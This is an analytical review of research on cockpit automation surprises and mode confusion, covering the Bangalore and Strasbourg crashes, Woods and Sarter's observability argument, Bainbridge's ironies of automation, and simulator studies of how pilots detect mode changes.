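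2. The pilot selected a lower altitude, apparently unaware that this phase had begun.
3. Because it had begun, the new selection put the aircraft into open descent, and the engines went to idle.
4. The automation used an excessive rate of descent to maintain the selected speed without power.
5. The mode annunciations changed, but a pilot who expected no change had little reason to look at them.
6. The crew discovered what had happened about ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

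Step 3 is an indirect mode change, which the system makes by its own logic without a direct instruction. The pilot touched a knob, but an action that normally stores a number had a different effect because of what the automation had done in step 1. To predict the result, the pilot had to know the rule and also know that the aircraft was inside the 200-foot band. Sarter and Woods infer from the outcome that he "must not have been aware" of this. If he was thinking something else, the sequence of modes would be the same, but the claim that missing feedback explains his action would be weaker.

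In the accident, selecting the altitude at that moment was an error of commission, the kind that research on word processors had already described. Failing to intervene as the aircraft sank was an error of omission. Sarter and Woods think errors of omission become more likely as automation gains autonomy, because a system that can carry out long sequences by itself can go wrong while the operator does nothing. A wrong setting may also have no visible effect for a long time, and the crew may have forgotten making it by the time it does.

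Sarter and Woods also describe an error that can happen without an indirect mode change. On one type of aircraft, pilots used the same display to set either a vertical speed or a flight path angle, depending on the mode. A descent of 2,500 feet a minute and a descent at 2.5 degrees looked almost the same on it. At a ground speed of 150 knots, a 2.5-degree path is a descent of only about 660 feet a minute, so a pilot who intended that path but was in vertical speed mode would descend nearly four times as fast as intended. Sarter and Woods treat such an error as a joint failure, in which a person has lost track of the mode and a machine gives the same input two meanings.

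Norman's proposed remedy would not have helped at Bangalore. An autopilot can report that it is correcting more and more for a dead engine or a leaking tank, but at Bangalore the danger came from the automation's own change of mode, so there was no growing correction to report. The crew needed to know that the mode had changed and what would happen as a result.

They also could not have known the system well without a great deal of study. The flight management systems of the period gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude. Sarter and Woods point out in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that this flexibility makes more work for pilots, who have to choose a mode and then keep track of it. Meanwhile, airlines were shortening their training courses. One of their responses was to teach a basic set of modes and leave pilots to learn the rest on the job. Woods and Sarter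 found it ironic that this postponed the hardest part.

### Observability and the presence of data

The instrument panel at Bangalore showed all the information about the mode, just as the tilted control wheel was in plain sight in Norman's two autopilot cases. To account for this, Woods and Sarter distinguish data availability from observability. Data availability means only that data exist somewhere in some form. Observability refers to the mental work a person must do to extract meaning from the data in a particular situation.

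By this definition, the same display can have high observability for one person at one moment and low observability for another. A pilot who wonders whether the approach mode is active can find out by glancing at the annunciator, but it doesn't help a pilot who hasn't thought to ask. Woods and Sarter therefore propose testing whether a display helps people notice more than they were looking for or expecting.

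The moving map in modern cockpits gives pilots effective feedback. It draws the planned route ahead of the aircraft, so a wrongly entered waypoint may appear as a line heading in an odd direction, and a pilot checking something else may well notice it. In 1998, pilots had no equally good display of the vertical path and had to work out the profile in their heads from separate indications. Woods and Sarter thought a display of the vertical path was probably necessary, but they acknowledged that it would be much harder to design.

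They are therefore sceptical of telling pilots to watch the annunciator more closely or call out every change. They say such instructions are generally ineffective in a changing environment, but cite no trial. They also expect little from minor adjustments to the annunciator, and think that adding an alarm for each new problem would provide more data but make the useful data harder to find.

The theory's central claim is therefore that designers must make automation more observable as they increase its autonomy, authority and complexity, or automation surprises will result. When automation acts autonomously, the pilot loses the cue of having just given an order. An unnoticed change can also do more damage if the automation has more authority. So feedback that was adequate for a simple autopilot, with a handful of modes displayed in one place, is inadequate for its successor, even if the new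 instrument panel is just as clear.

### How small problems grow

Woods took another idea, the "going sour" accident, from a study of anaesthesia incidents he did with two colleagues. In such an accident, something minor happens from which people could in principle recover, but they and their equipment turn it into a serious danger through a series of misjudgements and misunderstandings. Woods and Sarter suggest that some crashes investigators call "controlled flight into terrain", in which a working aircraft flies into the ground, would be better described as managed flight into terrain, because the automation was flying and the crew were supervising it.

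Such accidents look incomprehensible afterwards. A reviewer who knows the outcome can see many points at which somebody could have stopped the accident, and asks how the crew missed the critical information. Woods and Sarter treat this reaction as a sign that an accident belongs to the category. They also warn against fixing only the points the reviewer has spotted. New bulletins and revised checklists may help a little, but the next accident will follow a different sequence of events.

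Woods and Sarter thought these accidents were rare largely because skilled people compensated for flawed designs, and also because several things had to go wrong together, such as fatigue, weak cooperation between the pilots and an unusual situation. Pilots and airlines avoided certain features, wrote policies around others and passed on warnings. One training manager told Woods and Sarter that the most important thing to learn about the automation was when to click it off. They thought such accidents might be a significant part of the remaining risk in aviation, but acknowledged that only future events would show whether the share was growing.

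The theory also needs the escalation principle from *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994), which explains why coordination fails at the worst time. The more trouble there is in the process, or the faster events move, the more information people must handle to cope. They have to monitor and talk to each other more, and they need more from their machines.

If air traffic control changes the runway a few minutes before landing, the pilots must enter a new route on a keypad while slowing the aircraft, answering the radio and watching a series of mode changes. In cruise the same task is easy and both pilots have time to check it, so someone who watched the equipment only then would think it worked well. Wiener called such equipment clumsy automation because it adds work when the crew is already busiest.

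Escalation also makes it harder to give good feedback. As trouble grows, a crew may need more feedback, but they also have more competing for their attention, and a message that would be welcome at 35,000 feet may overload them at 1,000. A design that gives more feedback all the time can do what Woods literally asks for and still not give the crew the help they need.

### Literal-minded machines

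The Bangalore autopilot worked as its designers intended. In the lecture slides *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, Woods (2015) calls such machines "literal-minded", an idea he traces to a 1950 book by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (not the Wiener of the cockpit studies). A literal-minded machine can't tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in, so it does the right thing for the situation that its inputs and rules describe, even if the actual situation is different. For example, a thermostat that is working properly but sits next to a hot lamp will turn the heating off in a freezing house.

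Woods presents the questions pilots ask alongside replies he has heard from developers, including "System performed as designed". That reply is usually true of a literal-minded machine, but it doesn't resolve the problem, because the design assumed conditions that didn't occur.

In 2024 Woods and Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, combined this idea with the older diagnosis. They argued that automation with high autonomy and authority will eventually act on a false model, whatever its designers do, because no model covers every situation. Somebody then has to notice the error and redirect the system, but people notice late if the system is silent and correct it late if it is hard to direct. Their main example was the pair of Boeing 737 MAX accidents in 2018 and 2019, in which software acted on a false sensor reading. They objected to the claim that the automation in such cases did not fail,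 which holds only if "automation" means the software alone, without its sensors, its alerts and the controls for stopping it.

Dekker and Woods therefore demanded that organisations treat misbehaviour by strong, silent and hard-to-direct automation as a top-level failure mode in their risk analyses, test programmes and safety assurance. A failure mode is a way of failing that analysts list in advance and assess. They complained that designers handle this kind of misbehaviour case by case, using each subsystem's own tools. If it were a top-level failure mode, analysts would have to ask what happens if a powerful function does the wrong thing while all its software runs correctly. For every such function, they would work out what the crew would see, how long the crew would have and whether they could stop it.

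This demand is reasonable even if one doubts the rest of the theory. Operators do sometimes face machines that act on false inputs, and one can ask what they could do about it without taking a view of human cognition. The argument about cost is weaker. Dekker and Woods assert that better methods cost less than the long-term risk. They support this with disasters, which show how much a failure can cost but not how many precautions an industry would have to buy to prevent one.

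### Could the theory be wrong?

Woods went beyond Norman in three ways. Woods included automation that changes its own behaviour, whereas Norman dealt mainly with automation that conceals a disturbance. Norman asked for better information, and Woods added that it is of little use to someone who can act on it only by taking over completely. Woods and Sarter also widened the subject from the cockpit to training departments, manufacturers and regulators, each of which tends to look for the solution in somebody else's area.

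This breadth is a problem because people and automation share control of almost every modern flight, so a critic could call nearly any accident a coordination breakdown. The Everglades crash fits this diagnosis, as it fits the others. The test for a going-sour accident doesn't help much, because hindsight leads reviewers to say after almost any accident that all the data were available. Woods and Sarter's explanation of why accidents are rare adds to the problem, because they can credit the crew's expertise when a surprise ends well and blame poor coordination when it ends badly. Some researchers who run control-room experiments have complained that this work offers vivid stories but few concepts that an experiment could test.

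The definition of a surprise can also become too broad. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, analysed pilots' reports of unexpected automation behaviour, including alerts, disconnections and unexpected control movements. An autopilot that disconnects with a loud warning may startle a crew, but it is not silent. If every such event counts as support for the theory, the three conditions no longer exclude anything.

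Several of its narrower claims could be shown to be wrong, however. Woods and Sarter say that crews usually discover a mismatch from the behaviour of the aircraft, so simulator runs in which most crews caught it from the annunciator would be evidence against them. Their central claim also implies that if two groups of pilots fly with equally autonomous equipment, the group with the more observable displays should have fewer surprises or catch them earlier. If better displays made no difference, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

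*Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), a field survey, tried to compare two rival models directly. One locates the surprise in an individual's thinking, measured against a norm. In the other, people make sense of events together with their equipment. The survey data fitted the second model well. This gives some support to Woods's general outlook, but Dekker was one of the survey's two authors, and the good fit does not show that more observable automation would have prevented any of the events.

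The display experiment would be more informative because other diagnoses predict different results. A critic of over-automation would expect more benefit from returning some of the flying to pilots, and someone who blames operators would expect more from training and discipline, without any change to the displays.

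## The rival diagnoses: too much automation, and operator error

Norman told designers to make automation either less intelligent or more intelligent, but wrote almost entirely about the second option. Other researchers took seriously the idea of using less automation. They held that people who only watch a process lose the understanding and skill they would need to step in when it fails, however good the display. Many of the equipment's designers disagreed with all of these critics and held that crews had misused sound aircraft that needed no redesign.

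### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge made the classic argument against too much automation. She described its ironies, meaning cases where the result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. Designers automate because they think the operator is unreliable, but the designers' own mistakes can be a major source of trouble in a plant. The operator still has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both jobs.

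Her case begins with manual skill. In studies of process operators who had to move a plant from one steady level to another, experienced people made few adjustments and the output moved smoothly to its new value, while inexperienced people made it swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when. A former expert who has been watching an automatic controller may therefore be a beginner again. If the plant starts to swing after he takes over, he can't easily tell whether it is faulty or he has misjudged his own correction. Operators also usually take over only when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than average, but lack of practice has left them with less.

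Operators' knowledge also fades without use. They recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge thought that classroom teaching without practice would leave them with little they understood or remembered. She reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Her argument is therefore hard to check against early safety records, since the pilots who gave the automated airliners of the 1980s their good record had presumably learned to fly on older aircraft.

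Monitoring is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments, dating back to Mackworth's in 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Operators therefore need an automatic alarm, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also called the monitor's task impossible because a computer may weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, so nobody can check its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the plant's owners installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should overrule it.

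Some of this bears directly on Norman's remedy. Bainbridge pointed out that if the automatic control almost never fails, operators will not watch a screen that shows the correct value of every variable beside the actual one, and that a computer able to calculate the correct values could make the comparison and sound the alarm itself. She also speculated that a display that makes the state of the plant obvious at a glance might teach operators less about how the plant works, because research on memory suggested that people remember information better when they have had to work out its meaning. She granted that such displays help people react quickly.

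Bainbridge supported feedback too. Because automatic control can hide a growing fault, she wanted the automatic equipment to monitor the variables for unusual movements and to fail obviously, both of which are close to what Norman asked for. But she also recommended things that no display can supply, such as a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, where that was impractical, practice on a simulator. Her last irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

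Not all the experiments Bainbridge reviewed support manual control. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but that overall control in a complex cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots with an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, and more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. Bainbridge presumed that the autopilot was dealing with the problem in the first situation, while Johannsen and Rouse suggested that in the emergency it freed the pilots to think about other things. Automation may therefore reduce people's understanding of what it handles while leaving them more attention for other tasks.

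### Active and passive processing

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested the idea that watching is itself harmful in an experiment. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher known for her work on situation awareness, and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to decisions a person would otherwise make. They compared different levels of operator control and examined what happened when the expert system failed and people had to decide for themselves. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much control the operators had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost.

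Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations for such losses of awareness. Operators may stop paying close attention to a system that has been working well. Automation may also change the feedback they receive, which is Norman's diagnosis, or turn them from active processors of information into passive ones. Someone who chooses a route has to read the data, compare the options and predict their results, whereas someone who watches a program choose can take in the answer without doing any of this. Endsley and Kiris concluded that this shift from active to passive processing was "most likely responsible".

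This conclusion counts against Norman only if operators at every level of control saw the same information. If the automated version of the task showed them less, poorer feedback would explain the slow decisions just as well. Endsley and Kiris considered feedback as a possible cause and preferred another, which would make little sense if the displays had differed much. Still, "most likely" describes a judgement reached by weighing the alternatives, and slow decisions are only indirect evidence of how operators processed the data.

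Even if the displays were identical, the result would count only against a simple version of Norman's argument. He admitted that the crews in his own cases had the necessary information in view. He wanted equipment that would comment on its own difficulties, as a good first officer would, and holding the display constant does not test that. His thought experiment also raises a problem for the passive-processing explanation. A captain who lets the first officer fly is as passive as one who switches on the autopilot, so if passivity alone caused the loss of awareness, both captains should be equally unaware. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need a passive observer whose machine gives useful commentary.

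Another experiment shows an effect of involvement that is harder to attribute to the display. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots tracked, monitored and found targets at the same time. They always did the tracking and monitoring by hand, and only the targeting changed. Under full automation, the computer located and identified the target and released the weapon. Under partial automation, the pilot kept the final decision to release it. Pilots responded faster on the monitoring task when they kept that decision, although the monitoring task had not changed.

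That is a striking effect for one small act, but it concerns alertness during normal operation, and the pilots did not have to take over from the computer during a failure. The fully manual condition was not a good model either, because tracking errors were highest there.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber divided a control task into monitoring the displays, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out, and assigned these steps to the person, the computer or both. Thirty people took part, and the automation sometimes failed. When the automation worked, people benefited most from having the computer carry out the chosen action, but being removed from that step made them recover less well when it failed. Having the computer choose between options was associated with lower workload and higher situation awareness,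 which does not fit a simple rule that people know less when they do less.

The wider literature shows a similar trade-off. Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 studies in 2014. *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), a Chinese review of flight-deck automation, reports that they found more automation improved performance and reduced workload, but situation awareness and manual skill declined. Onnasch and colleagues called this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

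### How much to automate

Endsley's practical advice follows from these results. Her first recommendation for autonomous systems, as reported in the news article *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), is to use them "only where necessary to keep human engagement high". The *Automation* chapter of a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design standard has a similar rule, which it credits to Billings. Under this rule, designers should automate a function only if doing so improves system performance without reducing human involvement or situation awareness. Taken literally, that would rule out most automation, since automation is usually meant to reduce human involvement.

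Norman would have welcomed several other items on Endsley's list. She wants automation to be understandable and predictable, and mode changes to be highly obvious to the person in charge. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee, draws on her work and gives three causes of out-of-the-loop problems: poor monitoring and misplaced trust, poor feedback from the machine (Norman's diagnosis), and low engagement. The committee adds that making a system easier to understand helps only when a person is paying attention to it, and that people with other work to do will usually be paying attention to that work instead.

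The same committee found that people at intermediate levels of automation have better situation awareness than people supervising a fully automatic system, but that the improvement is generally too small to solve the problem. *User Centered Design (VII)* is more optimistic, and presents the study by Endsley and Kiris as proof that an intermediate design can make up for the awareness lost under full automation. The committee drew on a larger body of research, so its judgement deserves more weight.

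Designers could also hand the whole task back from time to time, much as Bainbridge suggested. The committee cites evidence that periods of manual control keep operators more engaged during those periods and help them retain their skills. However, Kaber and Endsley found in 2004 that the division of labour mainly affected situation awareness, while the proportion of time under automation mainly affected workload. A pilot who flies by hand every week may therefore keep the skill needed to take over but still know little about what the autopilot has been doing when a takeover comes.

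Automation can also make flights safer even if it makes crews worse at recovering from failures. Suppose that crews flying by hand have 10 serious accidents per million flights, and that the automatic system replacing them fails dangerously on 4 flights per million. If crews who have only been watching fail to recover in half of those cases, there are 2 accidents. If involved crews would fail in only a quarter, there would be 1. In this example, automation has doubled the share of failures that crews cannot recover from, but accidents have still fallen from 10 to 2. Automating would be a mistake overall only if the system's failure rate, multiplied by the share of failures the crew could not recover from, exceeded the accident rate by hand.

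Laboratory studies measure something like the crew's share of that calculation, but not the other two numbers. They give a good reason to keep people involved where doing so has little downside, since it might turn 2 accidents into 1. But they cannot show that an industry has automated too much, because giving work back to the crew may also bring back some of the 10 accidents that automation prevented.

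Researchers still make the argument about passive watching, most recently about AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out many steps by themselves. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, start from Bainbridge and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They describe users who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions and stop paying attention to what they approve. Approving an action is formally a decision, so giving people something to do is evidently not enough if the task demands no thought. This is a position paper, and it describes the evidence about agents as still emerging. Its proposed remedies include deliberate friction, training and staff rotation, but also interfaces that help people regain an understanding of what the system has been doing.

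### Sound aircraft and erratic crews

Woods and Sarter collected the replies designers gave in defence of their equipment when shown evidence of breakdowns between crews and automation. Some blamed "erratic" behaviour, or "brain burps" in otherwise skilled people. Others said that the system was effective and logical, and that the people who struggled with it were too old, afraid of computers or set in their ways. Some pointed out that customers had asked for the features, or that air traffic control had not kept up with what the new aircraft could do.

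These are paraphrases, and Woods and Sarter do not name a company. The only person they quote on this side is La Burthe (1997), who wrote that "clear misuse of automation" had contributed to crashes of "trouble free aircraft". He also objected to human factors specialists who, he thought, opposed automation as such.

There is a serious argument behind such remarks, even if they can sound like excuses. Thousands of crews flew the same aircraft with the same displays and landed safely, so something else must have made the difference on the flights that crashed, and it was often something the crew did. China Airlines Flight 006 fits this argument well, since two other crews had coped with the same engine trouble that week. Accident analyses of the 1990s counted human performance as a contributor to roughly 70 or 75% of aviation mishaps. Redesign also carries risks, because a new alarm can distract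 a crew from something more serious. Designers also had to keep new models compatible with old ones, use their suppliers' standard parts, and satisfy regulators on a budget. Woods and Sarter accepted that some of these pressures were real and serious.

The comparison with the crews who landed safely, however, is weak evidence that the design was not at fault. Suppose crews make a fatal mistake once in every 200,000 flights in a fleet with a confusing mode display, and once in every million in a fleet with a clear one. Over 10 million flights, the first fleet has 50 crashes and the second has 10. In both fleets almost every crew copes, and investigators of every crash find working equipment and a crew that made a mistake. Yet the confusing display accounts for 40 of the first fleet's 50 crashes. These figures are invented, and it takes experiments to find out whether real displays make nearly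 that much difference. But both fleets would have a long list of successful flights and a high percentage of human error, so neither statistic can show whether a display contributes to crashes.

Woods and Sarter objected to the misuse and over-automation diagnoses because both treat the crew and the equipment as independent parts, so that either "this electronic box failed or that human box failed". They did not want to blame designers instead, and wrote that nobody makes progress by trading pilot error for designer error. An accident has several contributing causes, each necessary but sufficient only in combination.

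In their account of modes, trouble can build up without any one party being at fault. Manufacturers add modes to suit different customers. Pilots and airlines use different modes, but all the modes remain available and add to the complexity. Airlines also disagree about which modes are basic enough to teach, and modes that do the same thing have different names on different flight decks. A designer may be right that a customer asked for a feature, but such requests may also be how the aircraft became so complicated. Removing a mode then requires agreement among manufacturers, airlines and regulators in many countries, some of whom compete with each other.

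This reply works better against La Burthe than against Endsley. Woods and Sarter treat "over-automation" largely as a slogan about automation in general, which is not what Endsley or Bainbridge argued. Woods and Sarter say that technology can improve or degrade human expertise depending on its design, but this leaves open whether a well-informed observer stays as capable as a participant. On the practical question, they are closer to Endsley than their rejection of the label suggests, because they wanted crews to be able to redirect the automation while it was working, and a crew that does so is no longer only watching.

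### Whether a machine can replace a person at one task

The over-automation and misuse diagnoses both assume that a task can be moved from a person to a machine, or back, without changing the rest of the work. For decades designers had divided tasks in this way, using lists of what people and machines each do better, known as Fitts lists after the psychologist Paul Fitts. Dekker and Woods argued in 2002 that such lists could not work, because a machine never simply substitutes for a person. When a machine takes over the steering, the pilot has new jobs, such as setting it up, checking on it and working out what it will do next, and each can go wrong in its own way.

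Dekker made the same case about ships with Margareta Lützhöft in *On Your Watch*, which follows the events that led to the grounding of the *Royal Majesty*. They argued that automation creates new paths to error and delays both the consequences and the chance to notice and recover. A helmsman who turns the wrong way sees the result almost at once, while a wrong setting in an automatic system may have no visible effect for hours.

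Bainbridge criticised Fitts lists in 1983 for ignoring how people and machines work together. For example, the lists count graceful degradation as an advantage of people over machines, because human performance worsens gradually as conditions get harder. A designer might try to build this trait into a machine, but a controller's gradual failure is hard to notice, so Bainbridge wanted automatic equipment to fail obviously.

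The argument about substitution also applies to removing automation. An airline that returned manual flying to its pilots would not recreate the flight deck of 1970. The flight engineer is gone, many pilots trained on automated aircraft, and air traffic control may give instructions that assume a flight management system. Some hand flying may still be a good idea, but its effects on the rest of the job would need testing, as a new autopilot's do.

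Some critics, including Dekker and Woods, made the same objection to the scales of automation that Endsley and others used in their experiments. These scales run from fully manual to fully automatic, with different ways of sharing the work in between. According to the National Academies committee's summary, the critics say the scales have no scientific basis or use, fix the division of labour in advance, and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Kaber and Endsley replied in separate papers in 2018. They argued that the scales give "semi-autonomous" a precise meaning by specifying how control is shared, and that they let researchers measure how each arrangement affects awareness, workload and performance. The level can also change from one moment to the next, and designers have to choose one whether or not they use a scale. This is a good defence of the scales as research tools, although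 two systems at the same level can differ greatly in how much they tell the operator. Some of Endsley's own results also support her critics. When she and Kiris gave more of a navigation task to an expert system, the people doing the rest understood the situation less well, so automating part of the task had also changed the part left to people.

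## Experiments on whether operators notice, and whether better signals help

When an aircraft's automation changes mode, the pilots may not notice, may see the new annunciation without realising what it implies, or may understand it but not know how to make the aircraft do something else. A better signal directly helps only with the first of these failures, so it matters which one an experiment has produced. Testing Woods's prediction that more observable equipment leads to fewer surprises requires comparing displays.

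### Surprises that pilots reported

Sarter and Woods began with a questionnaire that reused two statements Earl Wiener had put to Boeing 757 pilots. About 55% of Wiener's pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% agreed that the flight management system still had modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods sent 887 questionnaires to Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline and got 135 back. Of those who replied, 67% said that the automation still surprised them, and 45% that it had modes they did not understand.

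Experience made a large difference. Among pilots with less than 1,200 hours on the aircraft, 79% reported surprises, compared with about a third of those with more. Pilots who had previously flown another "glass cockpit", meaning an aircraft with a flight management system and computer-driven displays, also reported fewer surprises (42% against 72%). They were all flying the same type of aircraft, so pilots evidently learn to cope with some of what its displays fail to make clear. This gives some support to spending money on training rather than on new displays, although 1,200 hours is more than a year of airline flying. The percentages are uncertain, because only 15% of the pilots replied and those who had been surprised had more reason to do so.

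The stories are more informative. One group of 54 reports concerned entries that the computer rejected. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, which required different formats for the same instruction, and a pilot who chose the wrong one saw the message "Invalid Entry". The message was poor feedback because it did not help the pilot find the right format, but the pilot would hardly have missed it, so these reports have little to do with silent automation.

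Another 28 reports, about mode changes the pilots had not commanded, fit Woods's account much better. Usually, the aircraft was climbing or descending at a vertical speed the pilot had selected when its airspeed strayed outside the permitted range. The automation then stopped holding the selected rate and reverted to a mode that protected the airspeed, which could change the rate of climb or descent dramatically.

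The largest group of reports concerned vertical navigation, in which the flight management system calculates a climb or descent path and flies it. Most of these reports (38) were about how the system calculated and followed the path, and many of the pilots said they could not picture this. In one incident, air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and nobody updated the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft stayed level when it reached the point where it should have started down. By the time the pilots worked out why, the airspeed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. When they did descend, the computer flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the path, the aircraft accelerated to its maximum speed, and air traffic control received an alert. The crew discovered the mismatch from the aircraft's behavior, which is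 how Woods and Sarter say crews generally discover such mismatches.

### Twenty pilots and a set of planted problems

Sarter also sat in on 15 training sessions in which ten crews of experienced pilots were learning to fly the 737-300. Almost all the trouble with basic operations came in the early sessions. Later mistakes and questions were about how the parts of the system affected each other. Many pilots had learned what Sarter and Woods call recipes, which worked as long as the flight followed the expected course. A pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle does during take-off and climb but be unable to apply this to an aborted take-off.

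Sarter and Woods used the survey and the training sessions to design an experiment with 20 airline pilots. Fourteen had flown glass cockpits for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. Each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a motionless simulator built for teaching the flight management system. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control. During the flight, the pilots had to handle events based on the reported problems and answer questions about what the automation would do next.

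Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. More than 14 had trouble with seven other tasks, including most of those in this table.

| Event or question | What it tests | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the glideslope signal at about 3,000 feet | Noticing | Some took several minutes |
| Which mode indications will appear during the take-off roll? | Predicting | 5 expected both main indications, 12 expected one, 3 expected neither |
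| When does the go-around mode become available? | Predicting | 5 knew the altitude, 8 knew only that it depended on altitude |
| How would you abandon the take-off at 40 knots? | Recovering | 4 disconnected the autothrottle without prompting |
| How would you get out of approach mode late in the approach? | Recovering | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |

The glideslope is a radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. When the simulator cut the signal, the glideslope indication and the bars that show the pilot how to steer vanished from the display, while the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Sarter and Woods did not time the pilots precisely, but at a typical 700 feet a minute an aircraft at 3,000 feet is about four minutes from the ground, so a delay of several minutes uses up most of that time. They concluded that removing an indication is a poor way to signal a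 fault. This is the clearest case in their results of a display failing to alert pilots to a problem, since the pilots were attentive and looking in the right place.

During an abandoned take-off below 64 knots, the 737's autothrottle is still driving the thrust levers forward to take-off power, so they will advance again if the pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots described pulling back the levers, selecting reverse thrust and braking, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When Sarter and Woods asked them about it directly, three realised their omission, and two were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand just in case. One of the four who answered correctly thought disconnecting it was only standard procedure and did not know why it mattered.

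The pilots lacked knowledge of the system. A better mode display would not have corrected that answer, because they were describing a plan and had nothing to detect. In a real abandoned take-off, a pilot with a hand on the levers would get feedback by feeling them move forward. But Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who did not understand the autothrottle would think to keep holding the levers back.

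Pilots may need to leave approach mode quickly when a controller suddenly tells them to turn away from other traffic. On this aircraft, once the automation had locked on to both radio beams, the pilot could leave the mode by pressing the go-around buttons, by switching off the autopilot and both flight directors, or by retuning a radio. Six pilots thought pressing the approach button again would work, and five expected selecting another vertical mode to work. Woods complained about this failure of directability. These pilots would have known which mode they were in and what they wanted instead, but would still have lost time on attempts that did nothing.

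### How far the results can be pushed

With 20 participants, a result such as 16 out of 20 is imprecise. If these pilots were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. They volunteered, so the sample was not random, but one might expect volunteers to know the system at least as well as their colleagues.

The choice of problems matters more. Sarter and Woods built the scenario from known trouble spots to provoke the behaviour they wanted to study rather than wait for it. This is a sensible way to find out how people fail, but the 16 in 20 does not measure how often crews get into difficulty on the line, where pilots rarely abandon a take-off below 64 knots with the autothrottle engaged. Each participant also flew without a real colleague. If two pilots each had an 80% chance of missing something, and missed it independently, both would miss it 64% of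 the time. Real crews share the same training, so both pilots would probably miss it more often than that.

Some of the probes resembled an oral exam more than flying. A pilot who cannot say at what altitude the go-around mode becomes available might still recognise the annunciation when it lights up. Sarter and Woods consider prediction essential because a supervisor has to stay ahead of the automation, but people can operate many machines competently without being able to say what the machines will do.

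All 20 pilots also used the same displays. Sarter and Woods attributed the failures to both weak feedback and gaps in the pilots' mental models. They argued that the two aggravate each other, because pilots cannot correct a mistaken idea of a system that doesn't show them what it is doing. This is plausible, but the design cannot separate the two causes. Comparing experienced pilots with trainees helps a little. Five of the six trainees at least once entered new targets and then forgot to engage a mode that would use them, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. That error went away with practice. On most of the other problem tasks, including the abandoned take-off, experience made no major difference, perhaps because ordinary flying seldom teaches pilots about rare events.

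Some participants had not suspected the gaps. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods inferred that opinion surveys underestimate the problem, since pilots can only report confusion they are aware of. The same limit applies to a survey by Wiener and two colleagues in Flight Safety Foundation's *Flight Safety Digest* (1999). They followed Continental Airlines pilots who were moving to the 757 and found generally positive attitudes to cockpit automation, along with some worry about losing basic flying skills. Of the 147 usable volunteers, 99 completed all three questionnaires. Pilots can be content with equipment that they would misunderstand in an emergency, so these attitudes do not conflict with the simulator results.

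Pilots also protect themselves by choosing which automation to use. When asked to join a radio course at low altitude soon after take-off, 93% of the experienced pilots used a simple mode selected on a panel in front of them, while 83% of the trainees chose to program the computer. The preferences were reversed for an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, when more time was available, and 79% of the experienced pilots programmed the computer. The simpler modes generally respond only to a direct instruction, which removes the first of Woods and Sarter's three conditions for a surprise. If crews routinely choose these modes when they are busy, surprises should be rarer in service than the simulator results suggest, but much of the equipment would go unused when it might help most.

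### Changes that nobody asked for

Unlike the planted problems, *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) tested whether pilots would notice the automation flying in the wrong mode when they had made no mistake themselves. In the study, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 12 airline pilots flew landing approaches in a simulator by commanding a flight path angle. They monitored the approach on ordinary instruments and on a head-up display, which places flight information in the pilot's forward view. On one approach, the experimenter triggered vertical speed mode instead, and the aircraft began to sink quickly below its intended path. Ten of the 12 pilots failed to detect the high rate of descent before the aircraft had strayed significantly.

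The experimenter chose a confusion that had already killed people. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), a review for the US Air Force, attributes the 1992 crash of an A320 near Strasbourg to the same confusion. The crew meant to set a descent angle, but the automation treated the entry as a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. Accident investigators have to infer what the crew believed. In this experiment, the experimenter controlled the cause, so the pilots had certainly asked for one thing and got another. The head-up display did not protect them, even though it put information directly in their line of sight.

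With only twelve pilots, the true share who would fail to notice could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 55% to 95%. Even the lower end is alarming, because the pilots' task at that moment was to watch the approach. The result does not show how quickly they would have recovered once they noticed, or whether a clearer indication of the mode would have alerted them.

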